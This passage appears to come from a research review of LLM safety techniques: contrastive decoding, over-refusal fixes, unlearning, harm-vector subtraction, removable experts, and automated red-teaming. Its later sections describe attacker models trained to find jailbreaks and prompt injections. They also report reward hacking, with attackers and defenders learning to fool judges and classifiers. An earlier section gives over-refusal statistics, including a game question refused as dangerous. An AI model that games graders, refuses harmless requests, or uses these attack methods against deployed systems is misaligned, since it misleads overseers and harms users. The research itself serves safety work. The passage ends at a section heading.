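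Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result for unsafe copies in *CARE*, a study from the Qwen team at Alibaba. They subtracted the logits of a public uncensored copy of Qwen2.5-7B from those of the ordinary assistant. At full strength, this cut harmful answers from 12.3% to 6.6%, but answer quality collapsed. For answers that had needed no correction, the quality score, judged against GPT-4o's replies, fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

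Hu and colleagues blame intervening on every token of every reply. Their formula is probably at fault too. It subtracts the copy's logits from the assistant's, so at full strength, if the two models agree exactly, every logit becomes zero and every token is equally likely. Replies to harmless requests would then degrade most, because that is where the models should agree most. SafeInfer's formula leaves the probabilities unchanged when the models agree, which may explain why its mathematics score held up. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding subtracts only half of the second set of logits, so when the models agree, every logit is halved. This doesn't change the output, because the method always picks the highest-scoring token.

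CARE's remedy is to hold back the latest 40 tokens while a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, checks them. If the guard model flags them, CARE discards them and rewrites that passage, applying the contrast only to the rewrite. Harmful answers fell to 4.57% and the quality score recovered to 49.6. Hu and colleagues then dropped the uncensored copy and had the assistant write a short criticism of its own answer before continuing, which gave 4.53% harmful answers and a quality score of 56.0.

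The case for a separate unsafe copy is therefore weak, at least for models of this size. Using one clearly reduces harmful answers, but prompts and self-criticism achieve similar reductions and don't require anyone to store a harmful model. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers of contrastive methods often obtain the model to be subtracted by giving the original model a "reverse prompt". An unsafe copy might still be useful if an assistant's safety training made it resist every harmful prompt, because prompting would then produce no contrast.

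### Over-refusal

Any method that makes refusals more likely can also increase over-refusal. Researchers measure this with test sets such as XSTest, which contains safe questions with alarming words. SafeInfer raised Llama-2's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 17.8% to 20.1% and left Mistral's at 5.2%. SafeDecoding, an alternative method that boosts the tokens a specially trained safer model rates as more likely, raised Llama-2's rate to 80.3%.

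Qi and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal without making models less safe. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B refused to answer "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game. The most likely first word of its reply was "I", the start of an apology, with a probability of 61%. "Kill", which would have started a helpful answer, had a probability of 0.9%.

Their method, adaptive contrastive decoding, needs no harmful model. It runs the assistant with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and uses the difference between the two sets of logits to identify refusal tokens. It then makes those tokens either more or less likely, depending on two conditions:

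- The model has the same first choice of token with and without the prompt.
- Without the prompt, its confidence in its first choice is at least 90% of what it is with the prompt.

If both conditions hold, the model was apparently going to refuse anyway, and the method strengthens the refusal. Otherwise, the method weakens it. In the video-game example, weakening the refusal raised the probability of "Kill" to 90%.

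The results below are averages for Llama-3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, with 8 or 9 billion weights each:

| Method | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.52% | 99.48% |
| Always strengthen refusals | 48.04% | 99.85% |
| Always weaken refusals | 14.83% | 97.48% |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 19.16% | 99.55% |

The adaptive rule removed about a third of the mistaken refusals and left refusals of malicious requests almost unchanged. On ORBench, the hardest of the over-refusal tests, Llama-3's refusal rate fell from 67% to 31%, but Gemma 2's fell only from 79% to 63%.

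Jailbreaks could be a problem for this rule because it treats disagreement between the prompted and unprompted model as a sign of over-refusal. A successful jailbreak should produce the same pattern, since the unprompted model tends to comply while the prompted one still tends to refuse. The rule would then weaken a correct refusal. The malicious requests in the main tests can't settle this, since the models refused more than 99% of them without any help.

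### Unlearning by subtraction

Developers sometimes want a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private information or the text of a copyrighted book. Retraining the model without that material is the surest way, but it is very expensive. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result more cheaply.

The obvious way to make a model forget unwanted text is to fine-tune it to predict that text badly while still predicting a sample of other text well. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, point out two problems with this. There is no limit to how badly a model can predict a text, so training can continue until the output is gibberish. The sample also covers only a tiny part of what the model should remember, so the model can forget the rest.

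They did the reverse and trained a small assistant model to remember the unwanted material. When the main model runs, they subtract a multiple of the assistant model's logits from its own:

z_new = z − α × z_assistant

On everything else, the assistant model should give every token the same logit. Subtracting a constant c from every logit has no effect on the probabilities, because the constant cancels:

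exp(z_i − c) / Σ_j exp(z_j − c) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of −3, −4 and −5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. If the unwanted material is a biography of Isaac Newton, the assistant model should strongly predict "physicist" after "Isaac Newton was a famous", and subtracting its logits from the main model's makes that word less likely. After "Aristotle was a famous", the assistant model should favor no particular next word, so the main model answers as usual.

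Training therefore rewards the assistant model for predicting the unwanted text and, on other text, for giving every possible next token equal probability. Both goals have an end point, so training doesn't diverge. The assistant model also doesn't have to learn everything the main model should keep. Ji and colleagues built it from the first 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers plus a LoRA adapter, which left about 20 million trainable parameters.

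The method was tested on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictional authors. A model first learns about all of them and then has to forget some. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, the model's general usefulness stayed at 0.62, while it dropped to 0.53 with the best rival method. The method scored 0.48 and the best rival 0.29 on a measure of how closely the resulting model resembles one that never saw the forgotten authors, where 1 is ideal. However, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for authors it should have remembered fell from 98.2% to 85.9%.

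The assistant model also needed paraphrases of the unwanted text. Without them, it learned particular wordings, and the resemblance score fell from 0.52 to nearly zero.

In a second test, a Mistral model was fine-tuned on Harry Potter passages and then made to unlearn them. Afterward, it was slightly worse at reproducing them than before the fine-tuning. Its average score on six general tests was 66.9% both before and after the unlearning.

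Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the DExperts formula to make a large model forget information without changing its weights. They start with two identical small models and train one so that adding the difference between their logits to the large model's logits produces the forgetting. They tested this with two 7-billion-weight models correcting a 13-billion-weight one. Compared with fine-tuning the large model directly to the same level of forgetting, one version preserved more knowledge of real authors (75% against 52%) but less of the fictional authors it should have remembered (41% against 51%, both far below the original 96%).

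This approach assumes that a small model's preferences shift in the same direction as a large one's would, as *UCD* (2025) states for a similar method. The newest results support this assumption. In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) trained one small model on all the TOFU data and another on only the part to keep, then used the difference between them to steer a larger model. Across a wide range of settings, they couldn't statistically distinguish the result from a model retrained without the unwanted data. The method was weaker at stopping a model from reciting news articles word for word, a task that simple filters can do well.

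These methods hide knowledge without deleting it. For this reason, *SoK*, a review of unlearning research (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), classes logit subtraction as suppression. Anyone who holds the main model's weights can run that model without the correction. Ji and colleagues' assistant model is also a compact record of what the developer wanted to remove. This is a minor problem when the record contains facts about invented authors, but it would be a serious one if it contained knowledge about weapons.

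Merchant and Levy put the change into the weights by fine-tuning the main model to imitate the steered version, after which the small models are no longer needed. The fine-tuned model kept most of the benefit and resisted repeated attempts to extract the forgotten facts roughly as well as a retrained model.

### The running cost

If the main model has N weights and each of two helper models has n, total computation grows by about 2n/N. Two helpers with 1 billion weights each would add about 3% to the computation of a 70-billion-weight model, but Huang and colleagues' pair more than doubled the computation of their 13-billion-weight model. In the table, the figures marked "about" are estimates from the models' sizes and the number of passes. The others are Qi and colleagues' measurements of time per token.

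| Method | What runs | Cost relative to the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeInfer | Assistant and full-size unsafe copy | About 2× |
| Adversarial Contrastive Decoding | One model, two prompts | About 2× |
| Self-CD | One model, two prompts | 1.98–2.08× |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | One model, two prompts for the first 10 tokens | 1.02–1.05× |
| Ji and colleagues' unlearning | Model and 8-layer assistant model | About 1.2× |

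SafeInfer also must keep two full sets of weights in memory, whereas the prompt-based methods need only one. Adaptive contrastive decoding adds little computation because it stops after 10 tokens, when it is usually settled whether the model will answer or refuse. Extending it to the whole reply changed the results only slightly.

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) pairs a large model with a small one trained to be safe. The small model drafts several tokens at once for the large one to check. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the method took 5% to 13% less time than running the large model alone, but it raised Llama-3's over-refusal rate from 33% to 72%.

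None of these studies reports using its method in a deployed product. Outside companies would struggle to add these methods to a commercial assistant because, as Huang and colleagues note, providers have begun to restrict access to logits. The companies that run the assistants have full access, but the experiments offer them little guidance about current systems, because the assistants tested had at most 13 billion weights and none reasoned at length before answering. Qi and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode for their tests.

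## Can harm be subtracted from a model's weights or confined to a removable part?

A harm vector is the change that harmful fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. A developer subtracts it once, before anyone uses the model, so this method avoids the extra computation that subtracting predictions requires each time the model runs.

### Subtracting a harm vector

Here is an invented model with three weights, corrected with the steps used in *ProSocialAlign*:

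| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Harmful copy | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Harm vector (copy minus original) | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Keep only the largest change | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale by 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract from the original | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

Harmful training raised the first weight from 0.50 to 0.80, so the method lowers it to 0.35, a value that neither model had. This is not guaranteed to make the model safer. The method relies on the assumption that if a step in one direction makes a model more harmful, a step in the opposite direction makes it less harmful, which is more plausible for small steps than for large ones. The largest weight changes probably account for most of the new behaviour, so dropping the small ones limits the side effects.

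The assumption is easier to defend when a model has already moved in the harmful direction. Fine-tuning an assistant for a particular job, such as answering medical questions, often weakens its refusals even when the training data is harmless. Subtracting a harm vector then works as a repair. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria proposed this in 2024 and called it RESTA. Safety Arithmetic, which Hazra and colleagues published the same year, added a second step that adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs.

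*ProSocialAlign* also has a second step, in which another model steers each token towards empathy, truthfulness and three other qualities. Most of the method's benefit seems to come from this step. One score measures how well answers match a requested mix of the five qualities. Averaged over five test sets, a Llama 3 assistant scored 0.69 when the prompt simply described the mix, 0.67 with weight subtraction alone and 0.79 with the full method. On Mistral the figures were 0.58, 0.61 and 0.67. But the score mainly measures the manner of an answer, so it's a poor guide to how much harm the subtraction removed.

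### Repairing fine-tuned models

A harm vector also contains changes unrelated to refusals. Subtracting all of it, as RESTA does, can damage the skill the developer fine-tuned the model for. Two newer methods try to avoid this damage.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, start with a safety-trained assistant that has the same architecture as the model they want to repair. They train it on harmful answers, but during this training they replace the model with a linear approximation:

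f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ) · ∇f(x; θ)

Here f is the model's output for the input x, θ stands for the assistant's weights, and θ* stands for the weights after harmful training. In the approximation, doubling the change in the weights doubles the change in the output, and the effects of two separate changes add up. Adding and subtracting vectors relies on this property, which holds only roughly in ordinary fine-tuning.

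Next, Wu and colleagues set the size of the correction. They scale the harm vector to a tenth of the length of the change that the job-specific fine-tuning made. Then, in each layer of the network, they compare the main directions of the harm vector and the fine-tuning change to get an overlap score s. They multiply that layer's part of the correction by e^−s, so a layer with no overlap keeps all of it and a layer with a score of 1 keeps 37%.

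They tested the method on three public models based on Llama 3, specialised in code, mathematics and medicine:

| | Code: unsafe answers | Code: task score | Maths: unsafe answers | Maths: task score | Medicine: unsafe answers | Medicine: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 80.2% | 67.4% | 47.1% | 59.7% | 8.3% | 73.7% |
| RESTA | 2.0% | 61.6% | 4.2% | 44.3% | 23.3% | 61.7% |
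| EnchTable | 1.9% | 64.4% | 0.6% | 59.6% | 0.2% | 73.8% |

Meta's safety-trained version of Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the same questions. RESTA worked well on two of the models but nearly tripled the medical model's unsafe answers. The EnchTable figures are for the best of its three versions, which changes only the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. All three versions scored higher than RESTA on the tasks, and their highest rate of unsafe answers was 4.6%.

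The method was less effective on a Mistral model, where a version that changes only the attention layers cut unsafe answers from 64.8% to 15.0%. RESTA had almost no effect on that model. Some jailbreaks also still worked. When a request's purpose was misrepresented, the repaired code and maths models gave unsafe answers roughly 25% to 45% of the time, compared with about 60% for Meta's safety-trained model.

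On the code model, unsafe answers stayed below Meta's 3.0% only when the correction was about 10% to 14% of the length of the fine-tuning change. Beyond that range they rose again. Too much harmful training made the vector less useful, probably because the copy had started to memorise its examples.

In an experiment that removed one component at a time, removing the scaling steps left the code model's task scores identical to those of the unrepaired model, and 80.6% of its answers were unsafe. This suggests that the raw vector was too small to have any effect and that scaling mostly made the correction larger, whereas Wu and colleagues describe scaling as a way to protect the task from interference. With scaling but without the linear approximation, 63.7% of answers were unsafe and the task score fell by about 10 points, so both components seem necessary.

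Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to keep only the part of the harm vector that concerns safety. They make the vector by fine-tuning an assistant on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers. Then they run 128 harmful questions, paired with refusals, through the original assistant and record the output of each layer. They use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which those outputs vary most. They project the harm vector onto these directions, just as projecting the point (3, 4) onto the horizontal axis gives (3, 0), and use only the result. They keep more directions for layers whose outputs are spread over many.

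In their tests, some of the fine-tuning data was harmful, which made the repair harder. A Llama 3.1 assistant fine-tuned to sort questions by topic sorted 63% of them correctly but refused only 4% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. RESTA raised refusals to 33% but cut accuracy to 25%. With Zhou and colleagues' method, the model refused every request and sorted 64% of the questions correctly. The difference was smaller on Qwen2.5, where RESTA achieved 94% refusals and 63% accuracy, compared with 100% and 68% for Zhou and colleagues' method.

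These are good results for methods that need so few resources. But the main tests in the two papers don't include harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, so they leave open whether either method causes over-refusal. A model that had become too cautious about such questions could keep its scores on programming problems or topic sorting.

### Models with a different architecture

A harm vector lists one change for each weight, so it can only be applied to models with the same architecture. Wu and colleagues therefore need a new harmful copy for every model family.

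UniDetox, a method by Lu and colleagues, avoids this by storing the correction as text that any model can be trained on. They generate the text by contrastive decoding, favouring tokens to which GPT-2 XL assigns a higher probability than its toxic copy does.

Each new model then needs its own training run, though a short one. The evidence also concerns abusive language in models that continue text. Restoring an assistant's refusals is a different task, and text generated to avoid insults would probably do little to help.

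### Does harm have directions of its own?

All these methods work best if harmful behaviour and useful ability depend on different changes to the weights. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights.

They compared each base model with its safety-trained version and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. If safety has directions of its own, they would probably be among these. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training were more effective along these directions than along random ones. Any training seems to have a large effect along them.

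A second experiment mixed 20% harmful answers with 80% maths problems. Training the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on this mix raised its maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale of 1 to 5. Restricting the change to half of the directions kept a third of the maths gain and about two fifths of the increase in harmfulness. A filter that removed harm selectively would have kept most of the maths gain and little of the increase in harmfulness.

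Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of the changes from different kinds of training overlap, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The largest overlap was between harmful training and maths training, even though harmful training and safety training ought to have a lot in common, since they affect the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the models' internal activity, two sets of harmful prompts also sometimes had less in common with each other than with maths prompts.

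The harmfulness scores on the Qwen models stayed low, between 1.3 and 2.2, so some of the differences there are small. But the results were consistent across models and experiments, which is strong evidence against simple filters.

The result from Ponkshe and colleagues is weaker evidence against the repair methods, because they filtered the change made by fine-tuning, while EnchTable and LSSF leave that change in place and add a correction to it. A correction that overlaps with useful directions can still be worth making if the amount needed to restore refusals is too small to damage performance on the task. EnchTable doesn't require the directions to be separate, because it measures the overlap and shrinks the correction where the overlap is large. If the overlap is real, we would expect only a narrow range of correction sizes to work, as was the case on the code model.

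Zhou and colleagues rely on the stronger assumption that the safety directions are isolated from general ability. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they trained Llama 3.1 to resist jailbreaks. The training raised refusals on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but lowered the model's score on one test of following detailed instructions from 82% to 35%. They then projected the change in the weights onto their safety directions and added only the projection to the original model. Refusals again reached 98%, and the instruction score stayed at 82%.

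This is hard to explain if safety and ability are completely entangled. The two results may be compatible, since the researchers chose their directions differently. Ponkshe and colleagues mostly used the largest changes in the weights, which may reflect general learning, whereas Zhou and colleagues used the model's activity while it refused harmful questions. The LSSF paper doesn't cite the earlier objection or include overlap measurements that would test it. Applying both analyses to the same models would be more informative than either result alone.

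Even if this kind of repair fully restores a model's refusals, the underlying knowledge remains, so further fine-tuning could weaken the refusals again.

### Harmful adapters behind a router

Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged and puts whatever the model learns from harmful data into separate parts. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build SafeMoE, mainly on Mistral-7B. They trained up to 18 LoRA adapters, each on harmful answers about one subject, such as cybercrime or animal abuse.

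They then froze the adapters and trained a router, a small network that picks and weights two adapters for each token at every layer. The training data was 800 safe answers that GPT-4 wrote to harmful questions in four of the subjects. GPT-4 refused outright about 75% of the time, so the researchers kept asking until they had enough useful replies.

The goal is an answer that is safe but more helpful than a refusal. For example, if someone asks how to dump industrial wastewater in a river, the model should explain the harm and try to talk the person out of it. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones for informativeness from 1 to 10. With all 18 adapters, the share of safe answers rose from 17.4% to 90.8% and average informativeness from 5.6 to 8.1. The router had seen safe answers for only four of the subjects, but the others improved about as much.

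The improvement was larger than it would be for a typical assistant because this Mistral-7B was a base model with no safety training, and it received the questions as raw text, without the formatting that marks a conversation. Almost any safety training would have helped such a model. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues applied the method to a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 that already had safety training, safe answers rose from 31% to 67%.

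To find out whether the harmful data mattered, they changed what the adapters learned and trained the router on the same 800 answers each time. These are averages over the four subjects that the router saw in training, with one adapter for each:

| What the four adapters learned | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| A fixed refusal | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| 8,000 safe answers | 88.2% | 8.2 |
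| General knowledge, such as medicine and finance | 15.7% | 2.0 |

The refusal adapters produced the safest model, so SafeMoE's safety doesn't come from the harmful data. The harmful data appears to supply the content that makes the answers informative. Safe answers supply that content even better, but they are expensive to collect. When the safe adapters were also limited to the 800 answers, they produced safe replies only 73.1% of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than the harmful adapters.

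Harmful data therefore seems an inexpensive substitute for good data, at least in this experiment. Harmless text on the same subjects might work as well. The general-knowledge adapters don't settle this because their training data didn't closely match the harmful subjects. Hashemzadeh and colleagues say they would welcome a finding that harmless text works.

A mixture of harmful adapters can produce safe text even though the router can only add their effects, never subtract them. This appears to require selecting adapters anew for each token. When the researchers had the router select an adapter once, at the end of the question, and keep it for the whole reply, the answers became unsafe. When it selected one adapter per token and used it at every layer, 84% of answers were safe. The system also scored somewhat lower on MMLU and GSM8K.

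SafeMoE can't work without its harmful adapters. The router only chooses among them, so removing them would leave the original Mistral-7B. Anyone with the whole system could bypass the router or merge a harmful adapter into the main weights. Hashemzadeh and colleagues published their code but withheld the adapters.

### Parts that a developer can remove

Two designs from October 2026, one for image generators and one for language models, use a harmful part during training and leave it out of the released model.

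Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pristine Models* that unwanted images also teach useful things. A photograph of a rifle on a beach contains information about sand, shadows and camera angles. A developer who deletes every such picture to keep a model from learning to draw rifles also loses that information.

The method splits both the caption and the network. A language model divides the caption into a description of the unwanted object, "an assault rifle", and a description of everything else, such as a dark object resting on sand. The image generator's attention layers, which connect words to parts of the picture, process the first description in an unsafe branch and the second in a shared branch. Safe images also use the shared branch, and in some versions a separate safe branch. After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch.

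In a small experiment with handwritten digits, researchers treated 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and included thick strokes only among the unsafe digits. After they removed the unsafe branch, the model could not draw a 7, but it could draw a thick 3, even though its training data contained no thick 3s.

Their largest test used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images from the web. They chose 11 restricted categories, including weapons and copyrighted characters, which covered about 38% of the images. Five of the categories were harmless ones added to test the method. The quality score measures how well images match detailed prompts on safe subjects:

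| Training | Restricted prompts that produced the restricted content | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 29.06% | 84.21 |
| Safe images only | 0.11% | 79.30 |
| All images, unsafe branch removed | 1.63% | 82.31 |

The design recovered about 60% of the quality lost by training on safe images alone, according to one test, and less than 30% according to another. It also produced restricted content about 15 times as often as the model trained without any, so leaving restricted images out of the training data is still the safest choice when a developer can accept worse pictures.

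In an experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the researchers treated dogs as safe and everything else as unsafe. When the model ran without the unsafe branch, a classifier recognised the requested "unsafe" object in none of its images. When the researchers used the unsafe branch in place of the safe one, the classifier recognised the object in 42% of images for one architecture and 62% for another. The model also almost completely stopped producing recognisable dogs, which suggests that the two branches had specialised.

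Some knowledge still leaked into the parts that remained. When a prompt described an unsafe object without naming it, one version of the model drew it 6.2% of the time, compared with 40.2% for a model trained in the ordinary way. Adding the branches to a finished model and retraining it on all the data separated the two kinds of knowledge less cleanly than building them in from the start.

Language models present that harder problem, since developers usually want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model that already has it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REX for mixture-of-experts models. These models divide many of their layers into small networks called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Qwen3.5, one of the three models tested, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always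 active.

REX moves the hazardous knowledge into new experts in four steps:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for ordinary text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text changes only the old ones. The router also learns to send the two kinds of text to different places.
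3. Remove the new experts.
4. Apply a light dose of RMU, an existing unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text, to what is left.

The main test of hazardous knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, on which guessing would score 25%. The last two columns show general knowledge on MMLU:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | WMDP-Bio, new experts removed | WMDP-Bio, new experts reattached | MMLU, original | MMLU, new experts removed |
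|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 61.9% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 68.7% |

Jin and colleagues report that Qwen3.5 lost less than 3 points on MMLU, but they compare the model with and without the new experts. Compared with the original model, it lost 5.2 points. Between 57% and 75% of the losses on the three models came from biology and health questions, so the damage would matter more in a hospital than in a bank. Removing cybersecurity knowledge usually lowered scores less. The one bad exception was Gemma 4, whose score on school maths problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, though later fine-tuning recovered most of the loss.

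Reattaching the experts restored nearly all of Qwen3.5's hazardous knowledge, so a developer could offer the full model to approved researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. The developer would then have to protect the removed experts as carefully as any other harmful model.

The separation was less complete in Intern-S2. Before the final unlearning step, RMU, removing the new experts lowered its score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of ordinary experts had almost no effect, so the new experts did hold some of the knowledge. But most of the drop to 29.6% came from RMU, which suppresses knowledge in weights that the model keeps.

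That difference appeared after Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8% on WMDP-Bio, while Intern-S2 rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. Both stayed well below the models treated with RMU alone, which returned to 78.3% and 82.0%.

The comparison favours REX in one important respect, because the researchers reattached the new experts before this fine-tuning and removed them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb hazardous knowledge that the training brought back. A developer can do the same before releasing a model. But someone who downloads the reduced model doesn't have those experts, so any hazardous knowledge that returns during further training would stay in the weights.

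## How is a language model trained to attack other models?

An attacker model helps make another model safer by writing prompts that reveal where that model fails. Developers can then use the failures as training examples.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried this at DeepMind on a chatbot built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Until then, developers had mostly relied on people to write test questions by hand. The new method had three steps:

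1. A copy of Gopher wrote questions.
2. The chatbot answered them.
3. A classifier with 1.4 billion weights marked the offensive answers.

The attacker needed no training at first. The researchers gave it the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list until they had half a million questions. The chatbot answered 18,444 of them (3.7%) offensively. About 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set that paid testers had written to provoke chatbots, so people and models probably find different weaknesses.

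Some failures had an obvious cause. The chatbot told a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text. Another 1,709 answers repeated 13 consecutive words from that text, and when the attacker asked for phone numbers, the chatbot gave out some real ones. Perez and colleagues proposed repairs, such as deleting the joke from the training text, but their experiments only looked for failures.

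### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning improves an attacker by trial and error. The attacker's instruction usually states a goal and may include an example attack or a record of earlier attempts. A judge gives higher scores to the attacks that work, and training adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. This doesn't require access to the defender's weights.

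Most methods also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

total reward = R − β log(p_now / p_start)

R is the judge's reward, p_now is the probability the attacker now gives to the prompt it wrote, and p_start is the probability it gave that prompt before training. If β is 0.1, the penalty for a prompt that has become 100 times as likely is about 0.46. The penalty helps keep attacks readable, because the original model gives gibberish a very low probability.

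Padmakumar and colleagues set the reward R at 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a well-formed failure and −0.2 for garbled output. Their training algorithm has the attacker write several prompts for the same instruction and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight well-formed prompts succeed, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from them, so it helps to start with a model that sometimes succeeds.

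### Turning failures into training data

A successful attack gets a bad answer from the defender, but training the defender also requires a good one. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that produces both. The attacker and defender both started as Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA model with basic training in following instructions. People wrote roughly 2,400 harmful prompts to start the process and test the results.

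In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the defender answered them. Two automatic graders scored every answer for safety and helpfulness. If an answer was unsafe, the prompt became a training example for the attacker. If an answer scored well on both counts, it became a training example for the defender. Requiring helpfulness kept curt refusals out of the defender's training data. Both models were trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the selected examples, without reinforcement learning.

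| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's new prompts that got unsafe answers | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| Unsafe answers on a fixed test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |

The attacker kept up in the second round and then fell behind. The researchers stopped after the fourth, when the two models no longer produced enough useful training data. Helpfulness had fallen by 3% to 4% since the first round.

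The automatic grader measured an 85% reduction in unsafe answers on the test set, while human raters measured a 54% reduction, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The same grader had selected the defender's training examples, so the defender had probably learned to give answers that the grader scores well, as well as becoming safer. Human raters judged 4.2% of Llama 2-Chat's answers unsafe. Meta had made that model safer with the help of more than 350 people, and Ge and colleagues got reasonably close to its result with far less human work.

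### Attackers that repeat one trick

An attacker model can earn a high reward by repeating one successful prompt. When Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, the share of the chatbot's answers that were offensive rose above 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot responded badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model made the questions more varied but less often successful.

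*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step method. First, a language model produces a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether a reply achieves it. The attacker model then learns to write prompts for the goals it is given. Having a separate question for each goal is especially useful for prompt injections, because no general classifier can recognise a successful one. For example, a reply in French is a failure if the instruction to use French came from a web page, but not if it came from the user.

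Different goals can still lead to the same style of attack, so the attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. From the second attempt on, its reward is

R = success × difference × brevity

An attempt's difference score is 1 minus its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. Multiplying this by the success score prevents the attacker from making up for a lack of variety with a high success rate. A near-copy that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference gets 0.09 before the adjustment for length, while a new approach that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. The adjustment favors shorter attacks because adding random text is an easy way to make an attack look different.

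The similarity score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One version of the method first removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so the rest mostly describes the style.

The researchers, at OpenAI, tested the method with attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. These are the results for jailbreaks, with higher variety scores meaning more varied attacks:

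| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals and a reward for difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals and a reward for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning almost eliminated variety in the attacks. The full method restored much of it, but its attacks succeeded moderately less often. For prompt injections, the full method raised the success rate from 2% to 35% with little loss of overall variety. Results differed considerably between training runs, so the smaller gaps in the table may not be meaningful.

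### Attacks that fool the judge

The 79% success rate counts any reply that OpenAI's general classifier marked as harmful. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies achieved the specific goal, the two versions with a reward for difference succeeded only 3% of the time. The reward had averaged the general classifier's grade with the grade for the specific goal, and the attackers had mostly learned to produce real failures that satisfied the classifier but weren't the ones requested.

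An attacker that has to disguise a harmful request can change it into a harmless one, which the defender is right to answer. A judge that looks only at the original request may mistakenly count this as a successful attack. The remedy is to check that each attack keeps the meaning of the original request. In AdvGame, the method that *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* introduces, an attack that fails this check can never beat one that passes.

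How a judge gives its verdict also affects the defender's safety. AdvGame's judge compares two replies and picks the better one. When it scored each reply separately instead, the training curves looked better, but the defender gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a large set of disguised requests, compared with 8.5% under the original design. This pattern suggests that the models had learned to exploit errors in the scores.

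Simple computer checks have weaknesses too. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time and used a program to look for particular signs of success. The attackers often learned to trigger the program with fairly simple prompts. Training on many goals, with a language model grading replies against written criteria, largely solved this problem.

### Attackers that overfit to one defender

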